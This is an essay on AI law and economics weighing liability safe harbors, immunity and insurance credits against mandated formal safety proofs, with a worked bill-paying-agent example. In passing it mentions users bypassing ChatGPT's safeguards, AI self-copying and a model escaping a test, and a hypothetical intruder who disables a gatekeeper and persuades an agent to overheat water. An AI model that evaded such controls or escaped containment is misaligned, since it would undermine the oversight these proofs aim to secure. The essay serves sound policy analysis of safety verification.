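# Liability safe harbors and insurance discounts as alternatives to requiring AI safety proofs

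## Safety proofs and the proposals to require them

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Chip makers have used it routinely since about 2000. A prominent example in software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers built together with a proof of its correctness at enormous effort. Since 2023, a number of AI researchers have argued that the law should require something similar for powerful AI systems before anyone may deploy them. A government could instead reward companies that verify their systems, by reducing their legal liability or encouraging insurers to charge them less. Whether such rewards could persuade companies to verify when they otherwise wouldn't depends partly on what a safety proof is and who pays for it.

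### What a safety proof contains

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of safety proofs and divides the work into three parts. The specification is a precise statement of the property to be proved. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, on which the proof relies. The verifier supplies the proof or, failing that, a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

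One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence useful for making pathogens or toxins. The letters of a DNA sequence don't indicate whether it is dangerous, so applying the specification also requires a world model, here an account of how molecular structure relates to disease. With both, the system can try to prove that the risk from a particular sequence is below a fixed bound. If the biology in the world model is wrong, the system could approve a deadly sequence even though the proof contains no errors.

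Specifications vary widely in how hard they are to write. Engineers routinely specify collision avoidance for robots, or the safe region a drone must stay inside. "This chatbot never gives harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none at all to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. The useful near-term work is well below the top of that scale, in hand-written rules for limited properties.

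World models have a similar scale. Black-box simulators trained on data are near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are higher still. Errors in the world model add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. A guarantee for an AI system that runs for months therefore needs either a very good world model or regular renewal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for fixed periods and verifying them again at the end of each.

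The proof is the part that outsiders can most easily trust, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes up 300 lines of Python. Someone relying on the result has to understand the specification and the checker (and, one should add, the world model), but does not have to follow the proof, trust its author, or know whether that author was a human or a machine. This matters for any legal or commercial reward, since judges and insurance underwriters will not read machine-generated proofs thousands of lines long.

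Finding the proof has historically taken the most work. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues still described the burden as very high, even for simple properties of software, because it required highly specialised labour. AI is quickly reducing that burden. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates for "vericoding", in which a language model writes a program along with a proof that the program meets a given specification: 82% in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures date from November 2025 and have very probably risen since. Making proofs easier to find doesn't make the specification or the world model easier to get right, so those two account for more of the remaining work and doubt.

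### Proving the model or proving the gatekeeper

Proving that an AI model is safe is very different from proving that the software around it is safe. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted and nobody designed individually. Tegmark and Omohundro thought such networks "far too messy" for easy verification. They proposed letting a neural network discover a good algorithm, having AI tools rewrite the algorithm as conventional code, and then verifying and deploying that code. If this worked, the network itself would never be deployed. This ambitious plan depends on being able to extract what a network has learned.

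The alternative is to leave the model as it is and put a gatekeeper between it and the world, which is software that lets an action through only if it meets the specification. The term comes from a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) described the gatekeeper as a specialised AI that people would build with the help of frontier models. A gatekeeper can also be simple. In Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contract", the AI system proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action obeys the rules. The action goes ahead only if a small program verifies the proof. The idea extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In that technique, a program comes with a proof that it behaves safely, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

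Several groups have since developed versions for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the model must state its intended action in a rigid format, and an automatic solver tests the action against safety rules, so the model writes no proof. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), the agent attaches a short certificate that a verifier can check without seeing all the private data behind it. This may appeal to companies that want credit for compliance without opening their systems to outsiders.

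The clearest worked example is *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), which verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Such a framework is the ordinary software that turns a model's decisions into actions. The proof treats the AI model as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted type. Moon and Varshney first proved that an idealised version of the framework obeys the safety policy whatever sequence of actions it receives. They then proved that every step of the detailed model of the framework corresponds to a step of the idealised one, so the detailed model obeys the policy too. Because the proof assumes nothing about the AI model, the result holds even if that model is confused, malicious or far more capable than any today. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked them.

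The guarantee assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified layer, and a bug in the underlying operating system could break that assumption. It covers things like unauthorised network traffic, destructive file operations and irreversible payments, where the harm comes from an action crossing a boundary that a programmer can define, but it does not cover lying. PocketFlow is also deliberately minimal, and large businesses use much larger frameworks. Still, people can already produce this proof for a system built on an unmodified AI model, while nobody can yet produce a general proof that a frontier model is safe.

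The choice between verifying the model and verifying a gatekeeper also affects who would collect a reward. The developer, who builds the AI model, would naturally own a proof about it. A gatekeeper often belongs to the deployer, the business that uses the model in a product, which may know nothing about how the model works. Rewarding only developers would leave out much of the verification that is feasible now.

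### The case for a legal requirement

Tegmark and Omohundro made the strongest demand for safety proofs. They argue that testing can reveal problems but can't show that there are none, and that a sufficiently capable adversary, human or machine, will look for whatever the testers missed. They support their argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says roughly that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may well find it.

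The logic holds for whether a proof exists, but a law would have to depend on whether the company has found one. A system might be safe even though its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to find, and a proof requirement would keep that system off the market along with the dangerous ones. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept such losses because they think humanity's survival justifies considerable inconvenience and possibly very large expense.

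Their model for the law is the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to demonstrate that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, and companies would have to prove that their systems meet them. Enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code that comes with a valid proof of compliance. They also expect the rule to prompt private investment in verification, much as drug regulation led to heavy private investment in clinical trials.

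A few months later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put a more modest version to the US Senate. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before release, as already happens with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, he proposed starting with proofs that systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information or defaming real people. He said explicitly that a system could meet all these requirements and still do harm. Some of them would also be harder to prove than others. A gatekeeper could plausibly block self-copying, because it involves an action at a boundary, but defamation depends on what a sentence means and whether it is true, and no one has a good formal specification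 for that.

Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, would place the burden of proof on developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability. Their main evidence against relying on tests is that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though its makers had evaluated it for months. Their standard is more flexible than the 2023 proposal's, since a sound upper bound on the probability of harm can count as a guarantee. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, includes guarantees of this sort in a tiered licensing scheme. Systems weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence would face no requirements. Those strong in all three would need a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose) guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level.

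The most recent of these statements, Omohundro's 2025 essay in *Regulating AGI*, presents provable contracts as a replacement for regulation through lawsuits. Omohundro thinks liability law can work for today's AI but expects it to fail for much more powerful systems. Under this proposal, public bodies such as the US standards agency NIST could write contracts for common security properties, and many companies would share those contracts.

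Political support has not kept pace with the technical work. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. By May 2026, its director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on this was less likely, and the programme had turned to making verification tools faster and more widely useful, beginning with cybersecurity. Better tools make proofs less expensive but don't give companies a reason to obtain them.

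### The adoption gap

That reason is often missing because the company pays for the proof, other people suffer much of the harm it would prevent, and rivals who skip the work ship sooner. Omohundro traces the problem to companies' duty to their shareholders, which leads them to put profit ahead of preventing harm wherever the law allows it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "safety tax," where costlier precautions create a stronger incentive to disregard them. The adoption gap is the difference between the verification that would be worth its cost to society and the verification companies choose to pay for. It excludes proofs that would cost more than the harm they prevent. The gap may shrink without legal intervention, since companies can reuse specifications and tools once someone has paid to develop them.

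### Two rewards

A safe harbor is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated condition, here a verified guarantee. This liability mostly arises under tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation, called damages, without having had a contract with whoever caused the injury. Under negligence, or fault-based liability, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The European Union's draft AI Liability Directive, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) quotes, described the duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law"; the EU abandoned the draft in early 2025. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. American law applies this to abnormally dangerous activities and, as Aguirre notes, to wild animals. Defective products are a mixed case. Hyperdimensional's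 *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, explains that influential guidance for US judges has since 1998 been based on weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Where liability is joint and several, everyone responsible for the harm is answerable to the victim and they settle the shares among themselves. A safe harbor can move a company from strict liability back to negligence, which Aguirre proposes for provably safe AI among other cases. It can also take the milder form of a rebuttable presumption that the company took reasonable care, which the court must accept unless the other side brings enough evidence against it. Either way, some victims who would have received compensation will not.

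Insurers can also reward a company for a safety proof, by charging it less. A business pays an insurer a regular sum, the premium, and the insurer pays claims against the business up to an agreed limit. The insurer sets the premium by adding its own costs, a margin for uncertainty and a profit to the claims it expects. A premium credit is a discount for a safety measure, like the one a homeowner might get for a burglar alarm. An insurer can offer one without new legislation, but it needs grounds for believing that a proof will reduce claims, and the company must be buying insurance. The company then saves money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, whereas a safe harbor is worth money only to a company that expects someone might sue. A generous safe harbor also leaves a smaller premium to discount, because a company with less liability has less to insure.

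## When a reward makes a proof worth its cost

A deployer that cares only about money will verify its system if

C < L + R + S

A deployer gains from verification if C < L + R + S, where C is the yearly cost of verification, L is the yearly fall in the harm that the deployer itself pays for, R is the value of any legal or insurance reward, and S is the extra profit from customers who prefer a verified product. Verification is worth having for society if C is less than the fall in harm to everyone. The adoption gap consists of the proofs that meet society's condition but not the deployer's.

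The cost of a proof, C, includes more than writing it. Someone must also write the specification and check that it describes what the company wants, and engineers must repair the proof when the software changes. A gatekeeper will sometimes block a legitimate action, and C includes the resulting loss. A company can spread the one-off costs over the years it expects to use the software, which favors small, stable components over products that change every week.

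L is the harm the proof prevents, multiplied by the share of that harm the deployer would otherwise pay for in damages, settlements and refunds. That share is often well below one, because some victims never find out what happened, others can't prove fault, and many losses are too small to sue over. An insured deployer will receive much of L as a lower premium, so only the part of a premium credit that exceeds that saving counts towards R.

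How much business a proof brings in depends on who could get hurt. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that users harmed by an AI system can take their business elsewhere, while people who have no dealings with the company have no such leverage. A proof that an agent can't overspend a client's money might therefore win clients, but few customers would pay a DNA-synthesis company extra for a proof that protects strangers from a pathogen.

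### What proofs cost before AI wrote them

The best cost records come from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and frameworks, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The whole effort cost $362 per line of code, or roughly $3 million for 8,700 lines. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to take 8 person-years and cost $127 per line, because the tools now existed.

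Even the higher figure was below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. That level demands much less than a proof. But few companies need that certification. Most would compare the cost of a proof with that of ordinary development, and even the cheaper second kernel would have cost about twice as much as a conventional one. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of verification in commercial software to the time and skill it takes.

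The drop from 22.7 person-years to 8 also gives companies a reason to wait. The first company to verify a kind of product pays for tools and methods that its rivals can then reuse. Weil concedes a version of this problem in an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, which says that companies will probably underinvest in safety research even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, because others share the benefits. A reward that is the same for every verified company doesn't help much, since a late adopter collects the same R for a smaller C.

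Proofs also take disproportionately more work as specifications grow. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the proofs linking seL4's code to its specification run to about 165,000 lines, and cites evidence that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. At that rate, doubling a specification quadruples the work, but if the doubled specification can be split into two independent halves, the work only doubles. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) calls seL4's cost too high for most systems and describes an operating system, LionsOS, built from small modules that engineers could verify separately. Gatekeepers benefit from the same pattern because they can be small even when the AI model behind them is enormous.

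Proofs also have to be repaired when the code changes. When the seL4 team added one feature that changed less than 5% of the code, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. A company that updates its product every month could not do that much work for each update.

### How far AI has lowered the cost

AI has changed these figures quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. By 2026, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* could prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

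In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) took Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time, deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its core, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. Proving a single such lemma can take an expert hours or days. The model proved all of them in about 380 hours of running time with no expert help, 79% at the first attempt. But experts had already decided which lemmas to prove and stated them correctly, which is much of the difficulty in verifying a new system.

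In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system that wasn't designed for verification and whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days from idea to finished theorem, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. If both researchers had worked on nothing else, their labor would come to about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof. The xv6 proof models the hardware in much more detail than the seL4 proof, but it doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another, which the seL4 team eventually proved for their system.

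The human work on that project was still demanding. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. Most were short orders to finish some piece of the proof, but the long ones settled which abstractions to use, and few people could have written those, so the subscription bill is a poor guide to what a company would pay. The maintenance figures are more encouraging for business. The researchers updated the proof to a new version of the xv6 code 26 times, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code included an extra check that changed the specification.

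Evidence from commercial software is similar but weaker. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified at the German company secunet, and estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand. The range rests on one comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative. An encryption module that would have taken a junior developer about six weeks took six hours of supervision. For most modules, the agents proved only that the program would not crash or read memory it shouldn't, which is much easier than proving that it computes the right thing.

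A company also has to budget for attempts that fail. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects and asked for both working code and complete proofs. The best agent finished 27 of them, at about $106 per finished project, and 23% of total spending across the agents went to ten projects that none of them finished. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models those agents ran on, so the success rate is probably higher now. Better management of the agents also saves money. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports costs up to 30.9% lower than those of the strongest alternative.

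Specifications are harder to judge. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes formal specifications for existing programs at about 62 cents each, and compares this with five months of manual work to specify and verify a parser for security certificates. The parser was a much larger job than a typical test program, so the comparison exaggerates the saving. A cheap specification can also be wrong. While building their benchmark, Ye and colleagues found 38 defective specifications in the 43 projects, some of which had survived human review. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because no one had specified the order of the fields. The error became apparent only when the program failed to communicate with OpenSSH, an independent program that follows the same standard.

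*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person and a fleet of AI agents built a verified system in five weeks. It concludes that AI has cut the cost of producing proofs but has not by itself cut the cost of trusting them. That seems right. Writing proofs for suitable software now takes less labor, by a factor of perhaps 20 or more, while the labor of deciding what to prove and checking that decision has fallen by a smaller, unknown amount. A deployer's C therefore depends heavily on the split between these two kinds of work.

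### An agent that pays bills

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that pays bills from its clients' accounts. The figures in this example are invented. Without verification, the agent's mistakes cost clients an expected $400,000 a year. Of that, $300,000 comes from payments outside limits the clients have set, such as payments to unapproved suppliers or above a maximum amount. The other $100,000 comes from payments that are within the limits but still wrong, such as paying a forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier.

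A verified gatekeeper would cost $250,000 a year and remove 90% of the harm from payments outside the limits. The remaining 10% allows for cases where the proof's assumptions fail, such as when someone enters a limit wrongly or a payment route bypasses the gatekeeper. Expected annual harm would fall by $270,000, to $130,000, so society would gain $20,000 a year after paying for the gatekeeper.

The firm pays for half of all harm, and its clients absorb the rest. Verifying would save the firm $135,000 (half of $270,000) but cost it $250,000. Leaving aside any extra sales, it doesn't verify.

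A legislature might offer a narrow safe harbor, which frees verified firms from liability only for payments outside the limits. Once the gatekeeper is running, $30,000 of harm from those payments remains, and the firm would have paid for half of it. The safe harbor is therefore worth $15,000, which brings the total benefit of verifying to $150,000. A broad safe harbor would instead cover all harm from the agent's payments, excusing the firm from half of the remaining $130,000. That is worth $65,000 and brings the total benefit to $200,000, still $50,000 less than the cost of verifying.

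Suppose the legislature instead makes unverified firms strictly liable for everything, while verified firms keep paying for half. An unverified firm would owe $400,000 a year and a verified one $65,000. Verifying now saves the firm $335,000 a year, so the firm does it.

| Legal rule | Firm pays if unverified | Firm pays if verified | Benefit of verifying | Verifies at $250,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
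| No reward | $200,000 | $65,000 | $135,000 | No |
| Narrow safe harbor | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Broad safe harbor | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| Strict liability for unverified firms only | $400,000 | $65,000 | $335,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability for all firms | $400,000 | $130,000 | $270,000 | Yes |

Strict liability for every firm, with no safe harbor, would also be enough to make the firm verify, because the firm would keep the full $270,000 that the gatekeeper saves. In this example, most of the incentive comes from the higher liability. Adding lighter treatment for verified firms makes the incentive too strong, because the firm would then spend up to $335,000 on verification, although the gatekeeper prevents only $270,000 of harm.

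### Why the safe harbors fall short

A safe harbor can't excuse a firm from more than it owes. The bill-paying firm owes $200,000 a year in damages if it doesn't verify, so verifying can save it at most that much, however generous the safe harbor. If the proof costs more, the legislature has to find the rest of the money somewhere else.

Another weakness of the narrow safe harbor is that it is worth less to the firm the better the proof works. Let K be the harm of the kind the proof covers, e the fraction of it that the proof prevents, and s the share of harm the firm pays for. Verification saves the firm s × e × K, and the narrow safe harbor then excuses it from paying its share of the remaining harm, s × (1 − e) × K. This second amount shrinks as e rises, and it is zero if the proof is perfect.

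The two amounts add up to s × K, so the total no longer depends on e. A gatekeeper that stops 90% of the bad payments and one that stops 10% would both bring the firm $150,000. Under a narrow safe harbor, the firm should therefore buy the cheapest proof that qualifies. It would spend $100,000 on a nearly useless one that prevents $30,000 of harm, if that were the price. The broad safe harbor has the same flaw, and it also removes the firm's financial reason to guard against forged invoices.

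All of this makes the value of a safe harbor depend on background liability, meaning what the company would owe without it. For AI companies in the United States that may be rather little. Weil expects courts to ask whether a company adopted well-established safety practices, and not whether it should have released such a system in the first place. On this view, a developer that did all the standard training and testing would probably escape liability if a criminal then bypassed the model's safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were likely to fail. A developer in that position already has most of what a safe harbor could give it. (The bill-paying firm is more exposed, since its clients could also sue for breach of contract, and half is a guess at where that leaves it.)

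In theory, courts could close the gap without a safe harbor. The standard economic model of accidents assumes that a company minimizes the sum of what it spends on precautions and what it expects to pay for harm. Under strict liability it pays for all harm, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A negligence rule can lead to the same result if courts require exactly those precautions, because the company then escapes liability by taking them. A court that followed this model would treat the missing gatekeeper as negligence, since $250,000 would have prevented $270,000 of harm. The firm would owe that $270,000, so it would buy the gatekeeper instead.

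Courts are unlikely to do this while verification is too rare to count as a well-established practice. They might once it became common, but by then there would be little need for the safe harbor. Legislatures can move faster. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would hold a model's developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen the act. An exemption from a law like that would be worth much more to developers than an exemption from negligence liability. It would also be worth less as a presumption that victims can rebut than as immunity.

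### Changing the figures

Changing some of the example's numbers, such as the cost of the proof, overturns its result. The narrow safe harbor changes the firm's decision only if the proof costs between $135,000 and $150,000, and the broad one only if it costs between $135,000 and $200,000. Below $135,000, the firm would verify anyway, so a broad safe harbor would only shift $65,000 of losses a year onto clients.

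AI could bring the cost into that region. If $150,000 of the $250,000 goes to writing and repairing proofs, and AI cuts that cost by a factor of 20, the total falls to $107,500 and the firm verifies without any reward. If only $50,000 goes to proofs, the total falls to $202,500, and even the broad safe harbor leaves the firm $2,500 short. Someone designing a reward would want to know which case is more realistic, but the published evidence is mostly about proofs and doesn't settle the question.

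The safe harbors work better when the background share is higher. If the firm paid for 70% of all harm, the broad safe harbor would raise the benefit of verifying to $280,000, which is enough to justify the cost. The narrow safe harbor needs a share above 83%, but above 93% the firm verifies without any reward. The narrow safe harbor therefore makes a difference only to firms that already pay for 83% to 93% of the harm they cause, and those firms already have strong reasons to verify.

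Higher fees from clients might also make verification worthwhile for the firm. Clients currently absorb $200,000 of losses a year, and would absorb $65,000 if the firm verified. Well-informed clients should be willing to pay up to $135,000 more in fees, and the firm needs only $115,000 to cover its shortfall. But clients would have to recognize at least about 85% of the gatekeeper's value to them, which is a lot to expect of people who can't read the proof. If the losses fell on strangers instead, clients would no longer have this reason to pay more.

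Legal defense costs matter more than any of these. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) assumes for simplicity that the legal system costs nothing to run, but companies pay lawyers even when they win. Suppose the bill-paying firm spends 25 cents on its defense for every dollar of harm, or $100,000 a year without verification. The gatekeeper cuts this to $32,500 by preventing harm, so verifying is now worth $202,500 before any reward. The narrow safe harbor raises that to $225,000 if it also ends the lawsuits it covers, which is still too little. The broad one raises it to $300,000, which is enough for the firm to verify.

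So a company with little liability for damages may still value a broad safe harbor highly, because it avoids the cost of being sued. In the example, the broad safe harbor makes a proof worth its cost once yearly defense costs without verification exceed $50,000, while the narrow one does so only above $133,000. Both figures assume that courts dismiss the covered claims early and cheaply. If victims can argue at length about whether the specification was right or whether the firm kept its proof up to date, the firm will avoid damages but still pay legal fees.

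Strict liability may not make an unverified firm pay for every dollar of harm, as the example assumed, because it only removes the need to prove fault. Victims still have to notice the loss and trace it to the agent, and the firm has to be able to pay. If unverified firms paid for three-quarters of the harm, verifying would be worth $235,000 to the firm, and it would decline. It would verify only if unverified firms paid for at least 79% of the harm. If all firms were strictly liable, with no concession to verified ones, that share would have to be at least 93%. Between 79% and 93%, the lighter treatment of verified firms changes the firm's decision, and this is the strongest argument for combining a safe harbor with strict liability.

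It would be hard to persuade companies to accept the combined rule. The bill-paying firm now loses $200,000 a year to claims. Under the combined rule it would pay $250,000 for the gatekeeper and $65,000 in claims, or $115,000 a year more than now, before any savings on lawyers. Weil thinks the fear that liability will stifle innovation is overstated, because a technology as valuable as AI's supporters expect would still attract plenty of investment after companies had paid for the harm it does. That may well be true of the industry as a whole, but a small firm that makes less than $115,000 a year in profit would have to raise its prices or close.

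## Legal forms of safe harbor and the AI laws that use them

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* detail Aguirre's plan to move provably safe AI from strict liability back to negligence. Building or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous AI system would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict, joint and several liability for any harm the system did. To qualify for the safe harbor, the developer would have to write a safety case guaranteeing that the system was safe, secure and controllable, and get it approved by a government agency or a government-credentialed auditor.

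Since 2025, several US states have taken up a looser version of this idea. A private body checks an AI system against a safety standard, and a company whose system passes gets better treatment in court, which has ranged from near-total immunity to permission to tell the jury about its certification. Recent bills call this body an independent verification organization (IVO) and require the government to license or designate it.

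A hypothetical lawsuit shows how much the legal form matters. A management company uses an AI agent to run the boilers in its apartment buildings. A gatekeeper checks every command, and engineers have proved that, if the temperature sensors are accurate, it blocks any that would heat the tap water above 50°C. An IVO has certified the whole system. Then one sensor drifts, the water reaches 70°C, and a tenant suffers serious burns. The company's maintenance log contains three warnings about the sensor that nobody acted on. The tenant sues both the company and the developer of the AI model.

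### From strict liability back to fault

Under Aguirre's default rule, the tenant would only have to prove that the AI system caused the burns, and could collect the full sum from either defendant. If the safe harbor applied, the tenant would also have to prove a failure to take reasonable care. The maintenance log would probably be enough to prove this against the management company. The claim against the developer would probably fail because the developer knew nothing about the sensor.

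Aguirre's design combines strict liability with a safe harbor, the arrangement that gave the firm that pays the bill its strongest reason to verify. It also makes executives and board members personally liable in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

But the design would do little to reward the kind of proof companies can produce now. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive get the same safe harbor without a proof. So do systems that use at most a tenth of the computing power Aguirre would allow for any AI, and their developers need only supply credible estimates. An agent trained only to run boilers would count as narrow and so need no proof, but one built on a frontier model might not qualify. A proof about water temperature would fall far short of showing that this whole system was safe, secure and controllable.

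The provable-safety route therefore matters mainly for the most capable systems, for which a general safety proof is not yet possible. Even for these systems, Keep the Future Human allows a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm instead. A developer would presumably submit whichever document an auditor would approve at lower cost, which is unlikely to be a proof for a frontier model.

### Immunity for certified developers

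Immunity protects a company even if it was careless. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes it for AI developers whose customers misuse their models. A legislature would set up a commission to license private governance bodies. Each body would publish safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers that signed up with it. Victims could not sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

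A developer would lose this immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked the developer's certificate for breaking the rules. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped from a test. It also would not cover liability under civil rights, consumer protection or other statutes.

Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a company that sells intelligence is even less able to foresee every misuse. He also worries that a single bad court ruling could set the American AI industry back by months in its competition with China. The comparison with telephones is imperfect, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can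 monitor how people use it. Ball lists both safeguards among the tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for. He thinks expert private bodies would set better standards for this work than judges and juries would.

In the boiler case, Ball's immunity would not apply, because a faulty sensor isn't misuse. Suppose instead that a former employee broke into the system, disabled the gatekeeper and persuaded the agent to overheat the water. The developer would then be immune unless the tenant could show at least gross negligence. The tenant could still sue the former employee and the management company. Ball's proposal would not protect the company, although the company owns the gatekeeper and its proof.

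Ball also describes weaker versions of the immunity. It could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, with only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care above it. Someone would then have to estimate the damage before any trial, and Ball suggests that the law name a neutral party to do so. A legislature could also protect victims by replacing the immunity entirely with a presumption, but Ball expects that some companies would then decline to take part in verification.

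Ball doesn't ask for proofs. He thinks the problems of understanding and controlling AI systems will probably never have perfect solutions and that developers will work through them piecemeal. His proposal leaves technical methods almost entirely to private bodies, so one of them could still write a standard that required a proof.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would also give developers immunity. It would cover errors by an AI product that a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses while serving a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how its model works and how it is meant to behave, and warn professionals about known failures. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the immunity. Because these requirements concern disclosure, a developer could qualify without verifying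 anything. The bill would not affect the boiler case, which involves no professional serving a client.

Immunity could also spare a company legal fees. If a public register shows that the company held a certificate, a judge can dismiss a covered claim early. An exception for gross negligence makes early dismissal harder, because the victim can ask for the company's internal records to look for evidence of such negligence.

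### California's affirmative defense

An affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove, defeats a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to businesses that follow recognized cybersecurity standards. A March 2025 draft of California's Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, offered one for AI. The state attorney general would designate private certifiers, which the draft called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. A defendant would escape liability for personal injury or property damage by showing that the AI system was certified when the injury happened. The only exception would be for claims of intentional misconduct.

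In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff called the result "near total immunity". It was broader than Ball's immunity because it protected deployers and users as well as developers, and it applied even when they were reckless or grossly negligent. In the boiler case, the management company would only have to produce its certificate. The log would show that the company had ignored three warnings, but not that it had meant to burn anyone, so the tenant would lose.

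The committee's staff gave a similar example. A company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover anything from the company or the developer. Staff added that a deployer would have a reason not to investigate the dangers of a certified system, because knowing about them might later look like intent. This goes further than the broad safe harbor in the bill-paying example, which only removed a reason to take care.

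The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that companies didn't need the defense. Courts already let a company argue that it took reasonable care by following a good standard. On this view, a certificate changes the verdict mainly when the standard was inadequate, which is when victims most need to be able to sue. The argument is strong about damages, but it leaves out legal fees and the risk that a jury will misjudge a careful company.

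Industry groups also opposed the draft, even though it offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and the trade association TechNet preferred established standards bodies to new ones. Both complained that the certifiers would exclude people who work in industry. A trade group's position on a bill doesn't show what its members would do once the bill passed.

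### Presumptions in California and Ohio

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. Under the May 1, 2025 version of the bill, as described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that a developer had exercised reasonable care if its system was certified at the time of the injury. The victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

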